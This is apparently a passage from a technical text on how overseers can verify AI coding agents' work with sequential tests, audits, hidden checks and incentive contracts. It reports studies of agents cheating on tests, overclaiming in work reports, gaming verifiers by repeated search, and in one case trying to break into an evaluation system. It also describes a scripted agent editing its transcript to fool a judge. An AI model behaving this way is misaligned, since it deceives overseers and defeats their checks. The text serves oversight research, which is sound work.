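An agent's own behaviour can make its progress signal wrong, unlike the noise in the previous section, which did not depend on what the agent did. The agent usually writes the code that its tests examine, and often runs the tests and reports the results too. Even without intending to deceive, it may report only the favourable results, keep trying until the verifier wrongly accepts its work, or raise its score without improving the work. An overseer can correct selective reporting by collecting the missing results, but once the agent has changed what a test measures, more results from the same test do not help.

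### Choosing which results to report

Wald's test and e-processes assume that the agent counts every result. Suppose a run is off track, so half of its checks pass. Whenever a check fails, the agent tests another randomly chosen part of the program and reports only that second result. The reported pass rate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Ignoring overshoot, Wald's test with 5% error rates classifies the run as on track 86% of the time, although every reported result is true.

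The omissions do little harm if every run makes them and the overseer knows it. On-track runs would then report a pass rate of 0.96 and off-track runs 0.75, and the overseer would need about 16 reported checks to tell them apart, instead of the usual 14. If only off-track runs leave out failures, on-track runs report 0.8, and the overseer needs about 380 reported checks to tell that from 0.75. Automatically logging every check removes the problem.

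Written reports give an agent more freedom to be selective. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Among 339 claims it also examined, which agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated how well the task had gone.

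*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files, for example in a security audit. The files fitted in each model's context, and nothing in the prompts encouraged the agents to exaggerate. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It claimed a full review in 53% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

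An overseer can therefore learn little from a claim of full review. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so, the claim would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.528 = 1.9, which would raise the chance that the agent had opened every file from 32% to 47%.

### Searching until the verifier errs

In the earlier example, each wrong answer had the same 5% chance of passing. That assumption fails when an agent searches for high scores, because the search favours answers that the verifier overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law: when a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the true goal) becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

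Suppose an agent's drafts have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the verifier scores them exactly, with one exception. One draft in a hundred is worthless but gets a perfect score. If the agent makes n drafts and delivers the one with the highest score, the draft it delivers has an average true value of

0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1)

The first factor is the chance that no draft is fake, and the second is the average value of the best of n genuine drafts.

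| Drafts | Average score of the winner | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The score keeps rising with more drafts, but the true value peaks at about ten. In general, the best number of drafts is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the share of fakes. If a better verifier caught nine fakes in ten, the agent could make 31 drafts, and the average value would reach 0.94.

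An unsuspecting agent does worse when the penalty for each draft is smaller. Reducing the penalty from 0.02 to 0.00005 raises the agent's reservation value from 0.8 to 0.99, and the share of fakes among the drafts it accepts rises from about 5% to half.

Ordinary noise has a milder effect, as in the noisy secretary problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explains the difference by how often very large errors occur. When errors follow a normal distribution, selecting for a high score does little harm. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values have, most of the highest scores come from huge errors, and among those scores a higher score is associated with a lower true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes an intermediate case, in which further selection is useless but not harmful, and argues for a principled limit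 on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the true value.

The effect also occurs with learned verifiers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against an imperfect reward model. Beyond some point, further optimisation lowered the models' scores on a better reward model used as the standard. The adaptive best-of-N methods described earlier share this weakness.

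*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a search for a working compiler kept whichever candidate passed the most visible tests. The search rejected a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set, and chose a candidate that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Across the study's 30 programming tasks, longer searches did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden results, and in some settings they widened it.

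### When to stop optimising a proxy

An agent that knew how common fakes were could stop at ten drafts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly adjusts an agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) to increase a reward. The rule requires knowing a limit on how far the proxy and the true goal diverge, rather than how common fakes are.

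A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. A reward assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the expected total reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding frequency. Each reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true goal.

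At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction. This also increases the true reward if the angle between them is less than 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, for example because it already takes some action every time it can. Training then has to move along the limit. The proxy reward still rises, but more slowly, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

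gain in proxy reward / size of policy change < sin θ × magnitude of proxy

The magnitude is the length of the proxy's list of numbers, leaving out any part that no policy can affect.

The rule follows from the angles. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the left side equals cos φ times the proxy's magnitude. In the worst case, the true goal makes an angle of φ + θ with the step, so the step reduces the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The paper's pseudocode appears to reverse the inequality, but the corollary that Karwowski and colleagues prove has it in this form.

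For example, if θ is 30°, then sin θ is 0.5, and training should stop once a unit of policy change raises the proxy reward by less than half of the proxy's magnitude. Suppose the next step is at 70° to the proxy, and the true reward has the same magnitude as the proxy. Each unit of change then raises the proxy reward by 0.34 of that magnitude, but its effect on the true reward could range from a loss of 0.17 to a gain of 0.77, depending on the true reward's direction. The rule stops training even if the true reward would have risen, because it is based on the worst case.

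Karwowski and colleagues tested this cautious rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but its caution lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The rule is therefore most useful where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

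The guarantee also depends on the stated angle, θ. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule, and if it is too large, training stops unnecessarily early. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. That is harder when an agent might discover a way to get a perfect score for worthless work, because a sample of ordinary behaviour may not include that exploit. The proof covers changes to a policy during training, so it doesn't establish when an agent should stop working on a particular task.

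### Raising the pass rate without improving the work

Wald's test assumes that off-track runs pass checks less often than on-track runs. An agent can break this assumption by making failing work pass. Suppose it raises the pass rate of an off-track run from 0.5 to 0.8. The results now have the same distribution as those of an on-track run, so every likelihood ratio should be 1. But the overseer still uses 1.6 for a pass and 0.4 for a fail, so they approve the run 95% of the time. An e-process has the same problem because its guarantee covers only off-track runs that pass at most half of their checks.

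The agent doesn't have to reach 0.8. The table shows how often the test approves an off-track run at each pass rate, ignoring overshoot.

| Pass rate | Test with 5% error rates | Test with 0.1% error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 24% | 7% |
| 0.66 | 50% | 49% |
| 0.70 | 68% | 85% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 99.9% |

Above about 0.66, passes add more to the running sum than fails subtract, so the test approves the run more often than not. A stricter test then does worse, because it collects more of this misleading evidence before it decides.

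If only some failing runs game the test, their share sets a lower limit on the error rate. If one in five does, the test approves 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23% of failing runs. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.23 = 4.1 instead of 19, and no number of further checks could raise it above 5. An operator therefore needs to know how often agents game their tests when they can't succeed honestly.

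### How often agents game their tests

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, measured this on small programming tasks with visible tests that no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of 180 impossible tasks, close to the one-in-five rate in the example. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, so cheating did not consistently rise or fall with the model's ability.

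Making the agent give up earlier would have prevented few of these cheats. In 16 of 55 cases the agent cheated before it had run any tests, and the number of consecutive failures predicted cheating no better than chance. Giving up early still makes sense when a task looks hopeless, but an agent that can see the tests may notice immediately that an honest solution won't pass.

Other tasks produce much higher rates. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments in ten categories, from mathematics to board games, and planted opportunities to cheat in most of them. The average cheating rate ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. These figures include unsuccessful attempts, and ordinary work offers fewer opportunities to cheat. Rates also varied widely between categories. For example, GPT-6 Sol cheated on none of the software tasks but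 on every creative writing task.

On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models. They found fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat and used fewer of those they found. A verifier that was adequate for an older agent may therefore be too weak for its successor. However, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relationship between cheating and ability, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

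In AISI's tests of hacking tasks with explicit rules, all five models tried to break the rules at least some of the time. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of attempted cheating of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the agent tried so persistently to get into AISI's evaluation system that it set off a security alert.

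Cheating can also distort the records that operators use to set stopping rules. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. An operator who based a give-up time on the highest estimate would let hopeless runs continue far too long.

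Impossible tasks may also teach agents to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks which agents could game, or could solve only by cheating, contributed disproportionately to misbehaviour. During a month-long review, the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for these and other faults. Anthropic also advises evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. Its tests of new models now include a task with no permitted solution.

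### Hidden checks and random audits

The direct remedy is a check that the agent can't see or change. If an off-track run passes 80% of visible checks but still only 50% of hidden ones, the overseer can ignore the visible results and apply Wald's test to the hidden ones. The overseer then reaches a decision after about 12 hidden checks on average, with the original 5% error rate.

The checks remain useful only while the agent can't learn from them. If each new fake has a 5% chance of passing the hidden checks, an agent that may resubmit after every rejection has a 64% chance of getting a fake through within 20 attempts. The overseer should therefore limit the number of submissions and give little feedback about why one failed.

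In the *SpecBench* experiments, agents passed nearly all of the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The largest gaps between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended work. The label is too broad, since the hidden tests required features to work together and were harder to pass honestly. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that worked only in isolation. Showing the agents more of the harder tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

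Hidden tests may help less on small tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests only slightly improved the detection of cheating on short programming problems, while a language-model judge did well in clear cases. In Ghosh's study, a judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules caught only 27. The judge also flagged at most 5 of 202 honest passes. But the judge was itself Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the cheats were easy to see in the code.

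A judge also needs records that the agent can't edit. Ghosh showed this with scripted agents, one of which altered its own transcript and deceived a simple judge that relied on it. A log that the agent couldn't reach still contained the actions missing from the transcript. Real agents may not alter their transcripts often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same opportunity in 40 runs and never took it. With good records, checking can be largely automatic. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in an agent's report with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, about 13 percentage points more than the same model scored when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

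Thoroughly reviewing every run is impractical, so the overseer can audit a random sample. The agent must not be able to predict which runs will be audited, and the overseer should select them after the agent has finished. If 59 audits of approved runs find no fakes, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of approved runs are fake, provided the audits recognise every fake. Audits measure how far the overseer can trust an approval, which further results from a compromised test don't.

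Audits can also discourage cheating if they affect an agent's reward during training. Suppose a solution earns 20 points, as in the give-up example, a fake that passes also earns 20, and a fake that an audit exposes loses 40. Admitting failure earns nothing. If audits expose a share x of fakes, a fake earns

20(1 − x) − 40x = 20 − 60x

on average. Cheating stops paying when x reaches one third. If an audit recognises 90% of fakes, the overseer must audit 37% of runs.

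Merely announcing a review can reduce cheating too. Ghosh added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and counted cheats on the same 60 impossible tasks.

| Added sentence | Cheats |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not cheat in this particular way | 1 |

Honest performance on solvable tasks barely changed. The plain instruction worked best although it mentioned no observer, so the effect may come as much from reminding the agent what the user wants as from making it expect to be caught. Such reminders worked less reliably in a study by Phan and colleagues, where they often reduced cheating substantially but did not eliminate it. Asking Gemini 3.8 Flash to submit its own work increased cheating.

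### Credit for admitting failure

An agent has less reason to fake success if it is also rewarded for honestly reporting failure. In the audit example, giving the agent 3 points for admitting failure lowers the share of runs that the overseer must audit from 37% to 31%.

Too large a credit makes the agent give up too soon. In the give-up example, an hour of work subtracts 1 point and has a 0.2 chance of success if the task is solvable. If stopping earns h points, the agent should continue only while its belief that the task is solvable exceeds

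1/(0.2 × (20 − h))

With no credit, the threshold is 0.25 and the agent gives up after seven failed hours. A credit of 3 raises the threshold to 0.29, so the agent gives up after six, and the plan's value to the overseer falls only slightly, from 4.31 to 4.24. A credit of 12 raises the threshold to 0.625, which is above the agent's starting belief of 0.6, so it reports failure without trying.

An agent may report its cheating honestly if asked. In Ghosh's experiments, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats while they worked, but disclosed all of them when Ghosh asked for a final report that included anything the user should know. In AISI's hacking tests, however, models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. When they didn't call it wrong, it was often because they considered the action allowed. The two studies used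 different tasks and questions, which may explain the difference. Asking takes little effort and an admission is informative, but an overseer should not treat a denial as strong evidence of honest work.

Agents can also game a reward for honesty. Anthropic undid three days of training on one model partly because it had learned to collect such a reward by adding excessive disclaimers. A disclaimer that appears in every report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help the overseer decide which runs to check.

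The scoring rule that Hathidara used to train confidence estimates avoids this problem, because giving the same warning on every run scores badly. But if success means passing the visible tests, an agent can fake a pass, state 100% confidence and receive the maximum score. A hidden check or an audit therefore has to determine whether the run succeeded.

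## Who should decide when to stop, the agent or its overseer?

An agent that can't fake its results can still influence a decision by choosing when to stop collecting them. In the off-switch game, the robot deferred to the person because its objective was to benefit that person. But an agent rewarded for approval, whether or not its work is good, has an incentive to stop as soon as it has enough evidence to get the work approved.

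*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits Wald's problem between two players. An informer runs the tests, pays for them and gains from approval whether or not the project is good. An evaluator decides whether to approve and gains only if the project is good. The main example is a drug company that runs trials to convince a regulator. For a software agent, the agent is the informer and its overseer is the evaluator. In the model, both players see every result and start with the same estimate of how likely the project is to be good.

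### Three ways to divide control

In Wald's solution, one person tests until their belief rises to an upper standard and they approve, or falls to a lower standard and they reject. When two players share the problem, the agent always controls the lower standard, because nobody can make it keep testing at its own expense. The upper standard depends on the rules.

Suppose that approving good work is worth 10 to the overseer and approving bad work is worth −30. At belief q, the overseer is indifferent between approving and rejecting when

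10q − 30(1 − q) = 0

which gives q = 0.75. An overseer who had to decide immediately would approve at any belief above that.

Under informer authority, the agent can ask for approval only once, and the overseer must then accept or reject the request. The agent stops testing and asks as soon as the belief reaches 0.75, because more tests could only put the approval at risk.

Without commitment, the overseer can refuse to approve and wait for more evidence. When it believes with probability 0.75 that the work is good, approval is worth nothing to it on average, so waiting loses nothing and might reveal that the work is bad. The overseer therefore keeps waiting until the loss from delay outweighs the value of more evidence, which happens at a higher belief. The agent expects approval to be harder to get, so it gives up sooner.

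Under evaluator commitment, the overseer announces a standard before testing starts and must keep to it. The best standard for the overseer is then lower than the one it would insist on without commitment. Lowering the standard slightly from that level does the overseer almost no direct harm, since that level was already its best response to when the agent gives up. The lower standard also makes the agent test for longer before giving up, and the overseer gains more from this than it loses.

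The table applies Henry and Ottaviani's formulas to an example. The agent gains 10 from any approval and loses 0.5 with each check. The starting belief is 0.5, and payoffs shrink by 2% with each check. The checks are about as informative as those in the pass/fail test, and the calculation ignores overshoot.

| Regime | Overseer approves at | Agent gives up at | Good work approved | Bad work approved | Agent's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
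|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer authority | 0.75 | 0.18 | 84% | 28% | 3.5 | 0 |
| Evaluator commitment | 0.90 | 0.30 | 61% | 6% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| No commitment | 0.97 | 0.45 | 20% | 0.6% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the overseer doesn't commit to an approval standard in advance, it almost never approves bad work, but the agent abandons four fifths of the good work. Both do better if the overseer commits. The overseer can't lose, because it could always commit to 0.97, the standard it would otherwise apply, and the agent gains because the overseer chooses a lower standard.

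Requiring the agent to disclose everything doesn't remove its advantage under informer authority. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, study a sender who can blur the evidence as well as choose when to stop. They prove that the sender can do no better than to show everything and persuade only by choosing when to stop. The proof assumes that each further delay does at least as much harm as the last, that the sender can't foresee later evidence, and that blurred reports never inform the receiver faster than full disclosure would.

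### Whose payoff counts

If tests are free and delay does no harm, informer authority leads to too many approvals. The agent tests until the belief reaches 0.75 or falls to almost zero. Because the average belief must stay at 0.5, it reaches 0.75 with probability 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. The overseer therefore approves all the good work and a third of the bad, and gains nothing on average, whereas an overseer who knew the truth would gain 5. With commitment, the overseer can insist on near certainty and get that 5, since the agent has no reason to give up.

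Costly checks can reverse this ranking if both players' payoffs are added together. In the table, the total is 3.5 under informer authority and 2.8 under evaluator commitment. If the checks were free but payoffs still lost 2% per check, the totals would be 6.0 and 7.0. Henry and Ottaviani prove that informer authority gives the higher total whenever research costs more than a certain amount, or at any research cost if discounting is strong enough.

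When testing is costly, the agent gives up too early under every regime, because it ignores what the overseer would gain from further tests. A higher approval standard makes this worse. The overseer ignores the agent's testing costs and the agent's gain from approval. With that gain included, approving good work in the example is worth 20 to the two players together and approving bad work is worth −20. They would therefore break even on approval at a 0.5 probability that the work is good, whereas the overseer alone breaks even at 0.75.

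Adding the payoffs is reasonable for a drug company, because its profits benefit someone. An artificial agent's reward, however, may be only a number used in training. If only the overseer's payoff counts, commitment is the best of the three regimes in the example and informer authority is the worst.

### Lowering the standard as evidence weakens

The overseer can do better than commit to a fixed standard. In the example, the agent gives up when the belief falls to 0.30, and the overseer then gets nothing. If the overseer lowered the standard from 0.90 to 0.80 at that point, the agent would continue until the belief fell to 0.21. The work would have a 15% chance of approval, and each approval would be worth 2 to the overseer on average.

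McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, derives the best rule of this kind. The standard for approval stays fixed until the agent is about to quit. From then on, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the overseer lowers the standard just enough to keep the agent testing, and never raises it again, even if the evidence improves. If the evidence falls to a fixed lower limit, the overseer rejects the work, because persuading the agent to continue would require too lenient a standard.

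The rule needs only two numbers, the current evidence and its lowest point so far. Work approved after a long struggle is more likely to be bad than work approved quickly, because the standard may have dropped by then. An overseer who audits approved work could therefore look more closely at late approvals.

The agent may also know more than the overseer at the start. McClellan shows that the overseer can then offer a fast track to agents that say they are confident. The fast track starts with a low standard, which jumps if early results are poor. An agent that exaggerated its confidence is more likely to get poor results and face the higher standard, which discourages exaggeration.

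### Deterring agents that know their work is bad

The overseer can also choose a test that makes it unprofitable to submit work the agent knows is bad, but whether a test does this depends on what the agent stands to gain from approval. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug company that pays $10 million for a trial that approves 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If there were then 20 useless drugs for every effective one and companies tested them all, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

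To deter such applicants, the test must keep the average reward for bad work at or below the cost of entry. If approval brings a fixed reward R and entry costs C, the test may approve at most C/R of bad work, which is 1% in the billion-dollar case. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) traces this approach to the economist Aleksey Tetenov, who in 2016 tied a test's threshold to the experiment's cost and the benefit of approval.

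Bates and colleagues extend it to rewards that vary with the strength of the evidence. A contract deters bad work exactly when the reward divided by C is an e-value, the counterpart of an e-process for a single look at the data. They also prove that these contracts are best for a regulator who doesn't know how common bad work is and wants to guard against the worst case. This is because, if almost every applicant has bad work, any contract that lets them profit does harm, while one that deters them at worst attracts nobody.

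Bates and colleagues consider simplified versions of US drug approval in which trials cost $50 million and approval is worth $10 billion. They estimate that a company testing a placebo would lose $44 million on average under the usual requirement of two successful trials, but would gain $444 million on average under a loose version of accelerated approval.

The guarantee covers only agents that are certain their work is bad. Suppose a software agent loses 2 points by submitting and gains 20 if approved, and the test approves 10% of bad work and 80% of good. An agent that is sure its work is bad breaks even. But one that gives its work a 5% chance of being good expects to gain

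20 × (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) − 2 = 0.7

To deter every agent with a belief below one half, the overseer would have to raise the fee from 2 to 9. Even that wouldn't deter an overconfident agent, and language models tend to overestimate their chances of success. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) instead has agents with different private beliefs choose from a menu of contracts with different thresholds, fees and rewards.

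### When the agent chooses when to stop

An agent that watches its results can stop when they look best. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) prove that a contract with one payment at the end deters bad work under every stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by the entry fee is an e-process. Under such a contract, an agent whose work is bad gains nothing on average by stopping at a lucky moment.

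An overseer that pays in instalments can't take money back if the evidence later weakens. Paying in proportion to the highest evidence so far would be too generous, because that peak can average more than 1 when the work is bad. Chugg and colleagues solve this by paying a fixed amount each time the evidence reaches a set milestone. By Ville's inequality, bad work reaches an evidence level of a with probability at most 1/a, so a payment of r at that level costs the overseer at most r/a on average. If the entry fee is 10, the overseer could pay 20 when the evidence reaches 5, another 60 at 20, and another 300 at 100. Bad work would then earn at most 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 on average, which is no more than the fee.

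In their model, the agent pays once, at entry. If it also has to pay for each test, it may give up on promising work too early, as in Henry and Ottaviani's model. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, address this by having the regulator refund part of the testing costs if it approves the product. In simulations based on antibiotic development, their protocol raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard protocols. The refund accounts for only part of that gain, because the standard protocols also don't test in stages.

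### Contracts for AI services

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) applies these ideas to a client who pays for a strong model but can't see whether the provider uses a cheaper one instead. Because the client may leave at any time, contracts that would work over a fixed period can fail.

Paying for each success doesn't work if the client leaves after the first one, because the provider then gets one payment whichever model it uses. On the leaderboard of programming agents that Velasevic and colleagues use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time at 8.05. Sonnet needs an average of 2 attempts to succeed, compared with 1.6 for Opus, but its total cost is 16 instead of 44. Paying only if every task succeeds doesn't work if the client leaves after the first failure, because the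 provider never gets paid.

Among the contracts that work for every permitted way of leaving, the one with the smallest maximum payment pays a fixed sum if the results so far are at least as likely with the promised model as with the cheaper one. In the leaderboard example, it pays after a success on the first attempt but not after a failure followed by a success, because the likelihood ratio is then (0.39/0.5) × (0.61/0.5) = 0.95, which is below 1.

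This can be expensive when two models perform similarly. If the client leaves after the first success, using the stronger model raises the chance of payment by only 11 percentage points and raises the average cost by 28. The payment must therefore be at least 28/0.11, or about 256. An honest provider would receive 156 on average for work that costs 44, and would still go unpaid 39% of the time. A more lenient test would reduce the risk of unpaid honest work but require a larger payment.

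In the leaderboard data, a contract designed to deter one cheaper model also deterred every other Claude model listed. But such a contract can fail to deter a model that is both less accurate and more expensive than the one it was designed against.

### When the agent searches on the overseer's behalf

In the models so far, the agent tests a single piece of work. An agent that writes several drafts and shows the overseer only one can also pursue its own interests through its choice of draft. It may prefer a draft that was easy to write, or one that passes the tests but is hard to maintain. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* uses the term "delegation gap" for the overseer's loss from handing over the search.

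*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) shows that the overseer can limit this loss by announcing a minimum quality and rejecting anything below it. If the agent examines a known number of options and the overseer can judge the one the agent proposes, the right threshold gives the overseer at least half of what it would get by searching alone, however much their preferences differ.

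The proof comes from prophet inequalities, which compare a searcher who must accept or reject each option on sight with one who sees them all in advance. The threshold θ is set equal to the average amount by which the best option exceeds it, counting zero when it doesn't. The best option is then worth at most 2θ on average. Let p be the chance that at least one option passes the threshold. The overseer gets at least θ when this happens, which contributes at least pθ on average. If only one option passes, the agent has to propose it, so the overseer also gets all of its excess over θ. For any given option, the chance that no other option passes is at least 1 − p, so these cases add at least (1 − p)θ. The overseer therefore gets at least θ on average, which is at least half the average value of the best option.

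The overseer often gets much more than half of what it would get by searching alone. Suppose an agent writes ten drafts with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its preferences are exactly opposite to the overseer's. Without a threshold, the agent delivers the worst draft, worth 0.09 on average. With a threshold of 0.77, it delivers the worst draft that passes, and the overseer gets 0.78 on average, including the cases where nothing passes. If the overseer searched alone, it would get 0.91 on average.

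The overseer needs to know how many drafts the agent will write, but not what the agent prefers. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove a similar guarantee when the agent must spend resources to find out which options on a known list are feasible. They leave open the case where each new draft uses resources and the agent decides how many to write, which is closer to how a software agent works. In that case, a high threshold might make the agent give up, just as a high approval standard does.

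### Keeping the other side from stopping

Overseers also decide when to stop, for example by cancelling a run or no longer reading its reports. Informer authority can break down if following the run takes effort, because the overseer gains nothing on average from the agent's tests and might as well decide immediately.

*Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) studies a listener who must spend effort to follow a speaker's evidence and can stop listening at any time, when neither side can make binding promises. In one equilibrium, the listener expects too little information and decides at once. The speaker, expecting this, makes a last attempt that reveals too little to be worth waiting for. In other equilibria, the listener expects useful evidence and waits, which gives the speaker a reason to provide it. When little effort is needed, the outcome can range from the speaker's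 ideal to full disclosure. An overseer who expects useful reports may therefore get them, but can't count on this without some form of commitment.

An informed party has more control if it can commit to a schedule of reports. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) shows that such a party can hold the other side's attention by releasing inconclusive news that leaves the other side indifferent between stopping and continuing. This suspense is useful when the informed party dislikes uncertainty about when the other side will stop. If it likes that uncertainty, its best plan is to tell the other side when to act, without creating suspense. A software agent that regularly reports that its work is promising but unfinished could hold its overseer's attention in the same way, even if every report is true. The overseer can reduce this influence by reading the test log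 directly instead of waiting for the agent's reports.

### Which assumptions hold for software agents

In these models, the agent can't forge results. For software, that holds only if the agent can't alter the tests or their log. Henry and Ottaviani's results also hold when the agent sees the results before the overseer does, provided the agent can prove what it found and the overseer knows how long the testing lasted. An automatic log of every check would provide both the proof and the duration.

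The overseer is less likely to know the agent's payoffs. A developer chooses the reward used in training but can't be sure that the trained agent pursues it. Without knowing how much the agent values approval and how much it loses by testing, the overseer can't predict when the agent will give up, so it can't calculate the best standard to commit to. The delegated-search threshold doesn't need this information. Contracts based on e-values need less of it, since they also deter agents that dislike risk, but they assume that the agent cares about the fee and the reward.

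Software agents differ from drug companies most in who pays for research. The operator usually pays for the compute, and long runs count against the agent only if its training penalizes them. Without that penalty, an agent that seeks approval will keep testing as long as approval remains possible. The overseer then has to set the standard of evidence for giving up as well as the one for approval, which is Wald's original problem with a single decision-maker.

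If the agent does face a penalty, an overseer who also pays for the compute may want fewer tests than the agent does. In the example, if each check costs the overseer 0.5 as well, informer authority is worth −1.7 to the overseer and the other two regimes are each worth about −0.1. Henry and Ottaviani show that an overseer who takes testing costs into account should sometimes commit to a stricter standard than it would otherwise apply, or block the research, to keep the agent from spending resources on work that is unlikely to be good.
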